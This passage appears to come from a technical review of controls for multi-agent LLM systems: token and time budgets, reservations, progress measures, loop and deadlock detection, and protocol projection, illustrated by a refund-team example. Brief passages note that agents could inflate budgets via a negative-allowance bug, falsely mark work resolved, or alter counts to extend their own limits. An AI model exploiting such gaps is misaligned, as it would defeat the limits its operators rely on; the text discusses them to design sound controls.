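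A loop can also run for days on few tokens. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person who owned neither agent prompted two agents on Discord to relay each other's messages. The agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or under 7,000 a day. A token budget large enough for real work might never have stopped them, but a one-hour time limit would have.

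*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 smaller overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. The most expensive overrun cost one user about $2,150. Overruns recur across these independently built projects, but Khan searched for budget problems, so the collection can't show how common they are.

### One budget for the whole team

When one agent hands work to another, the second agent needs a budget too. If every new agent received a fresh 50,000 tokens, an agent could get more simply by delegating. The parent should therefore pay for each child's budget out of its own. Let B be an agent's budget and c what the agent spends itself. The rule is

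c + (sum of its children's budgets) ≤ B

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this keeps the whole tree within the first agent's budget. The proof starts with the agents that have no children, each of which stays within its own budget. If each child and everything below it stay within that child's budget, then the parent and everything below it spend at most c plus the children's budgets, which is at most B. Repeating this step level by level extends the result to the top of the tree. The proof holds whatever the agents do, provided that code enforces each agent's own limit.

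For example, suppose the planner has 100,000 tokens and has spent 10,000. If it gives 40,000 to the checker and 25,000 to each payer, it will have nothing left for its final report. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs, and returning a finished agent's unused tokens to a shared pool.

The bookkeeping is simple, but mistakes in it can defeat the rule. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's, so that they can't both spend it. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent could have raised its own allowance by 10,000 tokens by giving its child −10,000. The next version fixed this. The system also prohibits a parent with a limit from having a child without one, and applies this separately to tokens, tool calls and dollars.

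*Agent libOS* (2026) instead charges every call to the agent that makes it and to all the agents above it. Either method has to handle agents that work for more than one parent. If two planners use the same checker, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) would keep their budgets separate, so that each planner's requests draw only on that planner's budget.

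Retries must not renew a budget either. Chen and colleagues give each subtask its token budget once and don't renew it for a new attempt or a new plan. The agents can't add subtasks with new budgets, and ordinary code checks the business records before it accepts a subtask as complete. If an interrupted subtask needs another attempt, the tokens come from a recovery pool for the whole run, which never refills.

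### Charging before the call

Parallel calls can exceed a shared token budget, just as the two payers exceeded the refund limit, if each agent checks the balance before the program has deducted the tokens used by the others' calls. Khan tested this with child agents that shared a budget. They exceeded it in all 30 trials without a lock on the counter, but never when a lock let only one agent at a time check and reduce the balance.

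The usual remedy is a reservation. Before each call, the program calculates the call's maximum cost, q, from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply. If less than q remains in the budget, it refuses the call; otherwise it subtracts q. When the call ends, it returns q − c to the budget, where c is the actual cost. As long as c never exceeds q, the total can't exceed the budget, however many calls run at once. A check alone isn't enough. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which holds the amount until the call is settled.

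Reservations can make a team stop before it has spent its budget. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly reduced this to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The estimate also has to be a true maximum. Khan warns that providers may bill reasoning models' hidden tokens beyond the reply limit, in which case the operator also needs the provider's own reasoning setting.

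A locked counter is enough if every programmer remembers to use it. Khan also wrote a version in Rust in which a program can hand over a budget but not copy it. Code that spends the same budget twice doesn't compile. This prevents the bookkeeping mistake, but the cap still depends on the arithmetic and the estimate.

### What limits did in practice

Ye and Tan chose the simpler method of counting usage after each call, and tested it in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, models from 2025. In the largest, which used 70 programming problems, one agent wrote code and another tested it. With limits, the agents had at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and their prompts showed how much remained. Without limits, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no budget information. Limits cut average use by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0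 to 52.9 percent, a difference of five problems that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

The reported average and variance imply that no run with limits used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the 50,000-token cap can't have caused the saving. The saving must have come from the smaller number of rounds and calls, the budget information in the prompts, or both, and the experiment changed them together. Budget information may well help, but it doesn't enforce a limit. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts.

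In the second experiment, three agents researched 50 topics with 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the agents' shares must fit within the total, but that rule covers only how the system divided the budget. One agent with a 40,000-token share used 56,000 tokens before the system stopped it. A system that deducts tokens after each call can block the next call, but it can't prevent the call that exceeds the limit.

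Time limits have the same problem if the program only checks the clock between actions, as this one did. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70 percent with no extended reasoning and an 8-second limit, 76 percent with a middle setting and a 10-second limit, and 86 percent with medium reasoning and a 30-second limit. Runs with the 10-second limit took 12.5 seconds on average, so a hard time limit has to interrupt the call while it is running.

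In one case from the smallest experiment, on 24 crisis messages, an agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything. With an iteration limit and an explicit quality threshold, it finished. Across all the scenarios, the agents with limits used 23 percent fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality.

### Stopping safely

A limit that just ends the program can leave the shop worse off than a loop would. Suppose the run reaches its limit after a payer has sent a $150 refund to the payment service but before the reply arrives. If the orchestrator records the refund as unpaid, the next run may pay it again, and if it records the refund as paid, the customer may get nothing. The orchestrator needs a third status, "unknown", and some way to resolve it later.

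*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* keeps a reservation in force while the outcome of an external action is unknown. Before sending the action, the program stores a permanent identifier for it. A payment service that recognizes such identifiers can report whether it made the payment, or accept the same request again without paying twice. Until the outcome is known, the shop counts the $150 towards its $1,000 limit, so the limit holds whether or not the payment went through. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only if the action definitely never started. If the action may have started and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. In both systems, correcting the accounts does not undo a payment.

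Ordinary code should manage the shutdown, because the agents may have no budget left and may have caused the stop. The orchestrator first refuses new payments, then waits a fixed time for replies to those already sent. It then releases any locks and reports each order as paid, rejected, waiting or unknown. The report should use the payment records rather than the planner's summary, which may be out of date. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, exceeding the turn limit raises an error, so the application needs to catch it and save the partial results.

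A run can often stop before it reaches the limit. An order in the clean run takes five steps and the final report takes one, so the orchestrator should start an order only if at least six steps remain. With eight valid complaints, the team has used 36 steps after the seventh, which leaves four. The orchestrator therefore does not start the eighth order and has the planner report it as waiting. Without this check, the run would end partway through the eighth order, possibly between the approval and the payment.

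A fixed limit will be too low for some good runs or too high for bad ones, so it helps to base the limit on the size of the request. A clean run with k orders takes 5k + 2 steps. If the shop allows 50% more than that, three orders get 26 steps and eight get 63. The photograph exchange would then end 14 steps sooner, and the large request would have enough steps to finish. The number of orders has to come from the customers' forms, since an agent that could change it could extend its own limit. Chen and colleagues similarly use earlier harmless runs to set token budgets before the agents start.

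To find out how many good runs a limit cuts off, the shop can copy some stopped runs into a test system with a simulated payment service and let them continue under a higher limit. If many finish correctly, the original limit is too low. A measure of progress could also help to tell a long run from a stuck one before it reaches the limit.

For live requests, stopped work should go to a person or continue on a budget included in the original allowance. If the queue automatically restarts a failed request, the new run must inherit the remaining steps and money, and any payments whose outcome is still unknown. Otherwise, the loop can continue through repeated restarts even though each run has a limit.

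## Telling whether a run is making progress

A hard limit ends a run whether or not the agents have finished their work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Bounded Loops* that their agent software always stops. They also describe a loop that, run after run, used up all its attempts and halted as they had proved, but accomplished nothing. The agent's process kept returning empty output, and no record showed this. A larger limit would only have made the failure more expensive. To catch such failures early, the orchestrator has to check during the run whether the remaining work is shrinking.

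### Livelock

In a deadlock every agent waits, so nothing happens and a timeout can catch it. In a livelock the agents keep reacting to each other but get no closer to the goal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives the example of robots that detect an impending collision and each back away to let the other pass. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) describes the equivalent for language models, in which two agents hand a task back and forth while each waits for the other's confirmation.

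In the refund team, suppose a payer receives the approval for the second order and returns it because it doesn't name the card to refund. The checker can't see card details, so it approves the same $310 again, and the payer returns it again. Both agents are following their instructions, no call hangs and no payment breaks a rule, but the customer gets nothing. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of the PraisonAI framework who reports this kind of loop: "tasks repeat in a loop, aggregator never runs, process never completes".

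### Measuring the work that remains

Paduraru and colleagues propose that the orchestrator keep a count of the remaining work, which they write as Φ:

Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries

For the refund team, an order is unresolved until a payer refunds it or the checker rejects it, and its approval is pending until the checker decides. Three complaints give Φ = 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. In the clean run, the first approval lowers Φ to 5 at step 4, and the first payment lowers it to 4 at step 6. The last payment brings it to 0 at step 16, when only the planner's report is left. The orchestrator should take these numbers from the approval and payment records, because if the planner could mark an order as resolved, a false claim would look like progress.

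Paduraru and colleagues' alarm fires when Φ fails to fall at any step in a window and the run hasn't ended:

Φ(sₜ₊₁) ≥ Φ(sₜ) for every t from k to k + w

They report no experiments with the alarm, and it would miss the dispute about the card. Suppose a payer has refunded the first order, and the other two have approvals but no payment, so Φ = 2. When the payer returns the second order, its approval is pending again and Φ rises to 3. When the checker approves it, Φ falls back to 2. This cycle can repeat forever, and the alarm never fires because Φ falls at every second step.

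The remedy is to require a new minimum. The orchestrator remembers the lowest value of Φ so far and stops the run if w steps pass without a lower one. Since Φ is a whole number that starts at Φ₀ and can't go below zero, it can reach at most Φ₀ new minimums. Each must come within w steps of the one before. So by step

w × Φ₀

either Φ has reached zero or the orchestrator has stopped the run. With w = 5 and Φ₀ = 6, that is 30 steps, plus one for the report. (If a designer gives the items fractional weights, each new minimum has to be lower by some fixed amount. Otherwise Φ could go 1, ½, ¼ and so on without end.)

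In the clean run, the longest wait for a new minimum is the four steps before the first approval, so w = 5 doesn't interrupt that run. In the run with the missing photograph, Φ reaches 4 at step 6 and stays there. The new rule stops that run at step 11 instead of step 40, which leaves plenty of steps for the third customer.

*Bounded Loops* includes a similar window. If m is the cap on attempts and j* is the last attempt at which the measured progress changed, the loop ends after at most

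min(m, w + j*)

attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with w = 3, m = 10 and a scripted worker that made progress on its first 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts. The loop stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts, as predicted. But here any change restarts the window, so a value that alternated between 3 and 2 would keep the loop going until it reached m. An earlier version of the window had never fired at all for some agents, because the program compared each result with a snapshot that nothing refreshed. Runs that go well can't expose a bug like that, so a developer has to stall a run on purpose and see whether it stops.

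### When the work grows

Sometimes Φ rises for a good reason. Suppose that after the first payment, with Φ at 4, the checker finds that one of the complaints covers two orders. The extra order and its approval raise Φ back to 6. Φ must now fall three times to reach a new minimum of 3, which takes seven or eight steps at the pace of the clean run, so a window of five steps would stop a team that was working well.

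A designer can allow for this with a reserve. Let D be the number of discoveries that the run may make, d the number still unused, and a the most that one discovery can add to Φ. The orchestrator then tracks

Ψ = Φ + a × d

A discovery raises Φ by at most a and lowers the reserve by a, so it never raises Ψ. If the orchestrator requires a new minimum of Ψ every w steps, then by the argument above the run takes at most w × (Φ₀ + a × D) steps. With two discoveries of two units each, this is 5 × (6 + 4) = 50 steps. The run still finishes as soon as Φ reaches zero, even if some of the reserve is left. Without a cap on discoveries there is no bound, because a planner could keep splitting its work into new subtasks forever.

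Reopening finished work causes the same difficulty, since it restores work that the measure had already counted as done. Bhardwaj and colleagues handle this with a pair of numbers, the reopenings left and the attempts left, which they compare like words in a dictionary: the first number decides, and the second matters only if the first is equal. A reopening may therefore raise the number of attempts left, because it also uses up a reopening. If a run allows R reopenings and each step v has mᵥ attempts, the total is at most

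(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

For example, if the checker and the payer each have three attempts and the run allows two reopenings, they can make at most 18 attempts between them. R, the number of reopenings allowed, has to be a single limit for the whole run. If each agent had its own allowance of reopenings and a reopening restored it, the checker and the payer could reopen each other's work forever without either running out.

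### How many steps a run should need

The new-minimum rule guarantees that a stuck run stops. It gives no reason to expect that a run will finish. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* that does, under certain conditions. Their setting is a team whose members share secrets in pairs, with a gate that checks every proposed exchange, but the argument works for any process with a rank. A rank ρ is a whole number that reaches 0 when the work is done, so Φ could serve as one. The theorem has these conditions:

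- In every unfinished state there is a helpful action that the gate allows, and every possible outcome of this action lowers the rank.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agents choose the helpful action at the next step with probability at least ε, where ε is greater than 0.
- No other action raises the rank, whether the gate allows it or not.

If T is the number of steps until the rank reaches 0 and x₀ is the starting state, then

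E[T] ≤ ρ(x₀)/ε

The proof is short.

1. At any rank above 0, the chance that the next step doesn't lower the rank is at most 1 − ε, whatever came before. The chance that n steps in a row fail to lower it is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. The average wait for a fall is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that the wait is longer than n steps. This is at most 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.
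3. The rank never rises, and each fall lowers it by at least 1, so at most ρ(x₀) falls are needed.
4. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the waits influence one another. The total is at most ρ(x₀) × 1/ε.

With a rank of 6 and ε = 0.3, the average is at most 20 steps. An average of 20 would by itself still allow nearly half of all runs to take more than 40 steps. The conditions imply something much stronger. After 40 steps, a run can be unfinished only if the rank has fallen fewer than six times. If each step has exactly a 0.3 chance of a fall, the probability of this is

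Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(40, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0086

A higher chance at any step only makes it smaller. A cap of 40 steps therefore cuts off fewer than 1 percent of runs. The result depends heavily on ε, though:

| Least chance of progress per step | Average steps, at most | Runs cut off at 40 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 79% |

### Whether real agents meet the conditions

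The refund team's clean run breaks one of them. At step 2 the planner sends the first case to the checker, and at step 3 the checker looks it up. Neither step can lower Φ, so the chance of a fall at either step is zero, not 0.3. A finer rank avoids this by counting every step that remains. Three orders at five steps each, plus the planner's opening note, give a starting rank of 16. If the agents take the right next step at least 80 percent of the time, the average run again takes at most 16/0.8 = 20 steps.

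A helpful action also has to exist. In the photograph exchange, there is none if the checker isn't allowed to decide without a photograph. The designer can fix this by adding an action that refers the order to a person and counts it as resolved. A helpful action can also fail, as when a payment call times out. This is less serious than having no helpful action, because the proof uses only the chance that the rank falls. If a payer chooses the payment 80 percent of the time and the service accepts 90 percent of payments, the chance that the rank falls is 0.72.

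The hardest condition to meet is the minimum chance ε, because it has to hold after every possible history. A developer can measure how often the rank falls in recorded runs, but that gives only an average. If half the runs had a 0.6 chance of progress at every step and the other half had none, the average would be 0.3, but half the runs would never finish.

There is some evidence that an agent's chance of finishing does drop sharply once it gets stuck. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning, on 100 tasks in a text game about finding and fetching objects. Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action more than twice in the same observed state, but only 3 of the other 64. Harder tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, but stuck runs still finished far less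 often than the overall success rate of 39 percent.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) prove a special case of the same result in *The 4/δ Bound*. A model writes code that must pass four stages of checking. If each attempt passes its stage with probability δ, the model needs 4/δ attempts on average. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched this formula closely, but the simulations drew each success with the assumed probability, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real models. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the probability drifts in practice, and suggest watching the success rate and resetting the context when it drops. Nasiri and colleagues have not yet tested their system, and they decline to state a general bound for LLM agents.

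The orchestrator can reduce this dependence on the model. If five steps pass without a new minimum, ordinary code can refer the disputed order to a person. Each referral permanently removes one order from the run, so three orders need at most three referrals, whatever the models do. Every customer then gets a definite status, though some have to wait for a person.

### Chances that shrink, and work that comes back

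A run can have some chance of finishing at every step and still never end, as in the photograph exchange when the chance fell tenfold with each lap. A much slower decline can be enough. Suppose that the chance at step n is 1/(n + 1)², so that it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. It never reaches zero. The chance that the run is still going after N steps is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(N + 1)²)

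Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so most terms cancel in the product, which is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)) after N steps. This is 0.75 after one step and 0.51 after 40, and it approaches one half, so half of all runs never end. The theorem requires a fixed ε to rule out this case.

The condition that the rank never rises is easier to relax. Computer scientists have long proved that ordinary programs stop by finding a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step until the program ends. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the versions for random processes, which include ranking supermartingales. A supermartingale is a quantity whose average next value, given everything so far, is no higher than its current value. In the simplest ranking version, the non-negative quantity V has to fall by at least ε on average until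 the run is done:

E[Vₜ₊₁ | history] ≤ Vₜ − ε

The bound V₀/ε still holds if some steps raise V, because V's net fall can't exceed V₀. For example, suppose each step of the refund team completes one unit of work with probability 0.4, brings one back with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. V then falls by an average of 0.3 per step, so a team that starts with six units again needs 20 steps on average.

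If each step is equally likely to complete a unit or bring one back, the average fall is zero and the bound no longer applies. Winkler and Kovács (2025), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*, use this kind of process to separate two properties. The process has almost-sure termination, meaning it ends with probability one, but its average number of steps is infinite, so it lacks what they call positive almost-sure termination. Starting from six units, about 65 percent of such runs would still be unfinished after 40 steps, so a proof of almost-sure termination is of little use to anyone who stops every run at step 40.

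### Stopping when the text stops changing

Many agent loops produce text, for which there is no obvious count of the remaining work. A common design has one agent write an answer and another criticise it, for a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried to end such a loop when the drafts stopped changing in meaning. A small model turns each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two successive drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way. The loop stops when the distance is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

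On the question "Are both cypress and ajuga genera?", for instance, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The rule stopped the loop at the fourth draft; with a fixed count, it would have continued to the sixth. A fuller version of the rule also stops the loop if the critic approves the draft, or if a judge (another call to a language model) finds that the draft's quality has not improved. Both versions have a six-round cap that no setting can disable.

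An earlier version of the project claimed that repeated revision must converge to a single fixed answer. Shrivastava withdrew this claim because nothing shows that a model's revisions bring different drafts closer together. The project still has a proof that the loop ends, but it depends entirely on the cap. Shrivastava calls the proof machine-checked, but it was checked by running a test suite, which is weaker than having software verify a formal proof line by line. The claim that the distances between drafts shrink on average from round to round is still a conjecture. They did shrink on average in the experiment, but they fell at every round in only about 5 percent of cases.

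The main test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, served as writer, critic and judge.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts stop changing, no judge | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full version with judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
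| Always three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |

The six-round baseline scored 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full version ran fewer rounds than the version without a judge but cost more than twice as much as the baseline, because it called a judge in every round. The version without a judge saved tokens, but always stopping after three rounds saved more, with no visible loss of quality. The first draft cost the least and scored highest, though its lead could be due to chance. Revision therefore probably didn't help on these questions, and a rule for ending it early could do little except reduce the cost. Most HotpotQA answers are short, and results might differ for longer documents. Picking the best draft for each question with hindsight would have raised the score by 0.115, but none of the rules could identify that draft.

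The method would work even less well for a refund team. "Approved $420 for order 1" and "Approved $310 for order 2" have nearly the same meaning, but the second approval is progress. The distances could also stay large without any progress if the checker and the planner kept arguing about the photograph in new words. For agents that use tools, records of their actions are better evidence of progress than the similarity of their messages.

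### Detecting repeated states

Checking whether a state has occurred before takes less computation and can also reveal a stuck run. At each step, the orchestrator hashes the state into a short fingerprint, which is always the same for the same data, and counts how often each fingerprint appears. If the fingerprint covered the complete state and everything was deterministic, one repeat would prove that the run was in an endless loop. When agents sample their output, a repeat shows only that the run has looped once and could do so again.

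The method's success depends on what goes into the fingerprint. If it includes the step number or the full history, no two fingerprints match. Yu and colleagues leave both out and use fields such as the location, the objects the agent holds and the actions available to it. Their rule pairs the fingerprint with the action the model proposes, and intervenes when the same pair would occur for the third time. The refund shop could use the status of every order, the agent, the type of action and the order number. It should leave out the wording of messages, because changing one character produces a completely different hash.

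Existing tools mostly compare tool calls. The coding system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent that it may be stuck after five consecutive calls with identical arguments. Any change to an argument ends the streak, so the check correctly ignores an agent reading through a file page by page, but it also misses one that repeats a failing search with one word changed. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, has separate detectors for repeated calls, for polling that returns nothing new and for two calls that alternate. According to its documentation, these detectors are off by default, and they warn after 10 repeats and treat 20 as critical, which would be half the steps in a 40-step run.

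A repeated call is much stronger evidence that a run is stuck if it also returns the same result. An agent that asks three times whether a payment has cleared may just be waiting. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one and gets an identical result, so that the agent learns nothing from it. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, runs with at least one such repeat failed 59.5 percent of the time, and runs without any failed 33.4 percent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48 and 12 percent. Such repeats are a warning sign, but a monitor that stopped Gemini at the first one would have ended slightly more runs that went on to succeed than runs that went on to fail.

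Agents also repeat themselves more often when software shortens their history to save space. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B looped in 29 percent of runs with its full history and in 57 percent when a summary replaced older messages. In a separate test, deleting the record of the latest call raised the chance of an immediate repeat from 3.3 to 48.8 percent. The orchestrator should therefore keep its own log for detecting loops, outside any context it shortens.

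Preventing repeats doesn't by itself produce progress. When Chen and colleagues refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B's success rate hardly changed, from 25.1 to 25.3 percent. Yu and colleagues had better results with Jev in the game about fetching objects, where making it choose a different action whenever it was about to repeat itself raised its success rate from 39 to 62 percent. Handing control to a larger language model for two steps raised it to 99 percent on average, even though this left more repeats than blocking did. The timing also mattered, since the success rate was 74 percent when the larger model took over about as often but at random moments.

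Some stuck runs never repeat a state. According to the thesis on transport robots, agents can go through one manoeuvre after another without returning to an earlier position. The refund team would have the same problem if its planner closed each failed subtask and opened a new one with a new number. Every fingerprint would be different, but Φ wouldn't reach a new minimum, so the rule based on new minimums would still stop the run. Comparing fingerprints also misses any cycle longer than the stored history, but the same rule stops those runs too.

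It makes sense to use repeated states as an early warning and run the expensive check only when they appear. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) does this for coding agents. When a simple rule suspects a loop, a language model reads a digest of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck or just slow, with instructions to let it continue at any sign of progress. This avoids the high cost of Shrivastava's full version because most rounds don't call the model.

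A loop detector doesn't help when one wrong action ruins the task. In a cooking game that Yu and colleagues used, an agent can destroy an ingredient it needs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games when it chose every action itself. When it took over only after Jev had begun to repeat itself, the pair solved 83. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev, and none reached the step limit.

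## Fixing who may send what, and when

A loop detector looks for repeated actions, so it misses runs that get stuck without repeating any. Suppose the checker won't approve an order until the payer confirms that the customer's card can take a refund, and the payer won't look up a card until the order is approved. Each sends the other a question and waits, and the software around each agent delivers no other messages until the answer arrives. Neither question is ever read, so the run stalls.

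This is a deadlock, in which every agent in a group waits for something that only another member of the group can supply. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) covers services that call one another, and treats one service as locked on another if it is waiting for the other's response and that response isn't in its queue. Here the checker and the payer are locked on each other. A timeout would end the wait, but the customer would still have no refund, and the next attempt could stop at the same place.

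Agents can also deadlock over shared resources. Suppose a payer has to lock both the customer's account and the refund ledger before it pays. If two payers handle refunds for the same customer, one may lock the account while the other locks the ledger, and then each waits for the other's lock. Coffman and colleagues showed in 1971 that such a deadlock needs four conditions at once: only one agent can hold a resource at a time, agents keep what they hold while they wait for more, nobody can take a resource away from its holder, and the agents wait for each other in a circle. A designer who removes any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* applies the four conditions to transport robots.

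### Language models as dining philosophers

The textbook case is Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can pick up a second one.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has language models play the dining philosophers. At each time step, every agent sees the state of its two forks, and all agents choose at once to grab the left or right fork, release or wait. If two agents grab the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. An agent with both forks eats and then releases them automatically. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork, even though one of them could still put its fork down. It also counts as a deadlock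 if time runs out before every agent has eaten a target number of meals.

With five agents, no messages and the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55, Grok 4.1 in 70, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13 percent. Copies of one model probably do worse because they tend to reason alike and grab at the same moment. When the agents acted one at a time, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 percent of episodes because its agents kept waiting until time ran out.

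The researchers then varied the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 or 30 episodes each:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| Prompt: predict what your neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
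| Prompt: sometimes wait before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt: even numbers start on the right, odd on the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages hardly helped, probably because the agents could announce their plans but not adjust them to one another. The improvement with ten agents comes from the round table, where the only possible circle of waiting has to include all ten. In a team with more varied dependencies, adding agents could create more such circles.

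The last two prompts use classical remedies. Resource ordering numbers the forks 1 to 5 and makes each agent take its lower-numbered fork first. If the agents were all waiting in a circle, each would hold a fork with a lower number than the one it wanted. The numbers would then have to keep rising around the table and return to where they started, which is impossible. Symmetry breaking makes one agent pick up its forks in the opposite order from the others. At this table the two remedies are the same, because the numbering reverses the order only for the agent between forks 5 and 1.

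*DPBench* uses both names more loosely. Its "resource-ordering" prompt gives the odd-and-even rule, which also prevents deadlock if everyone obeys it, because some neighbours then compete for the same first fork and the loser holds nothing. Its "symmetry-breaking" prompt advises waiting sometimes, which only makes deadlock less likely.

The odd-and-even rule gave the same number of meals in all 20 episodes, so the agents seem to have followed it. But it had the lowest fairness score of any condition, so some philosophers ate far more often than others. None of the 20 episodes deadlocked, but the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16 percent. The shop would do better to put the rule in ordinary code. If the orchestrator always locks the account before the ledger, the two payers can't deadlock over them, whatever the models do.

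In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), newer models took turns in a random order. With five agents, the deadlock rate was 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 percent for GPT-5.4. A low deadlock rate is not evidence of progress, since Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent of episodes but its agents never ate.

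For messages, the orchestrator can prevent circular waits without fixing any order. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent that asks a question sleeps until the reply comes. If another agent sends it a question in the meantime, it wakes and stops waiting, so the new question can't complete a circle. In the dispute about the card, the payer's question would wake the checker, which could then answer. But the two could also keep waking each other with the same questions, which would turn the deadlock into a livelock.

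### One protocol, several programs

A stricter approach is to write the whole conversation once, from the viewpoint of someone who can see every agent, and have software derive each agent's part, a step called projection. In a small example from *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026), a buyer sends a book title, a seller replies with a price, and the buyer accepts or declines. Projection turns this description into one program for the buyer and another for the seller, and every "send" in one has a matching "receive" in the other.

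For one refund, with a single payer, the shop's protocol could be:

1. The planner sends the case to the checker.
2. The checker looks the order up and decides.
3. If it approves, it sends the amount to the payer, which pays and sends the planner a receipt.
4. If it rejects, it sends the planner the reason.

Projection gives each agent only the steps that involve it:

| Protocol | Planner | Checker | Payer |
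|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Send the case | Receive the case | Nothing |
| Decision | Receive the decision | Look up the order, decide, tell the other two | Receive the decision |
| If approved | Receive the receipt | Send the amount | Receive the amount, pay, send the receipt |
| If rejected | Receive the reason | Send the reason | Nothing |

The projection adds messages that announce the decision, which aren't in the original protocol. Without them, the payer would wait forever for an amount after a rejection. The deadlock about the card also can't occur, because nobody could write it as a single list of steps, in which the card check comes either before the approval or after it.

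Programming-language researchers have developed this idea into multiparty session types. A global type describes the protocol, projection derives a local type for each participant, and a checker confirms that each participant's program follows its local type. *What Is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) proves eight published projection methods correct and four incorrect. With the incorrect methods, a system can pass the check and later reach a state that fails it.

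No type checker can establish what a language model will output. A designer can instead put each model inside an ordinary program that does the sending and receiving, or enforce the protocol on the model while it runs.

### Why the projected programs can't deadlock

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) puts model calls inside a program. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram with one vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. The paper's language describes sets of these charts using messages, actions, sequences, conditionals and loops. An action is a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the language specifies only the types of its inputs and outputs. Each conditional or loop specifies which agent makes the decision.

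The projection follows four rules:

- A message becomes a "send" in one program and a "receive" in another.
- An action goes only into the program of the agent that performs it.
- Steps in sequence keep their order in every program.
- At a conditional or loop, the deciding agent tells every other agent that appears inside which way to go. In a loop it does this before each lap and again at the exit.

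To show why these announcements are necessary, Bollig and colleagues describe a loop in which agent A keeps tossing a coin and agent B must take one step for each toss. Only A sees the coin, so B can't know when to stop unless A tells it.

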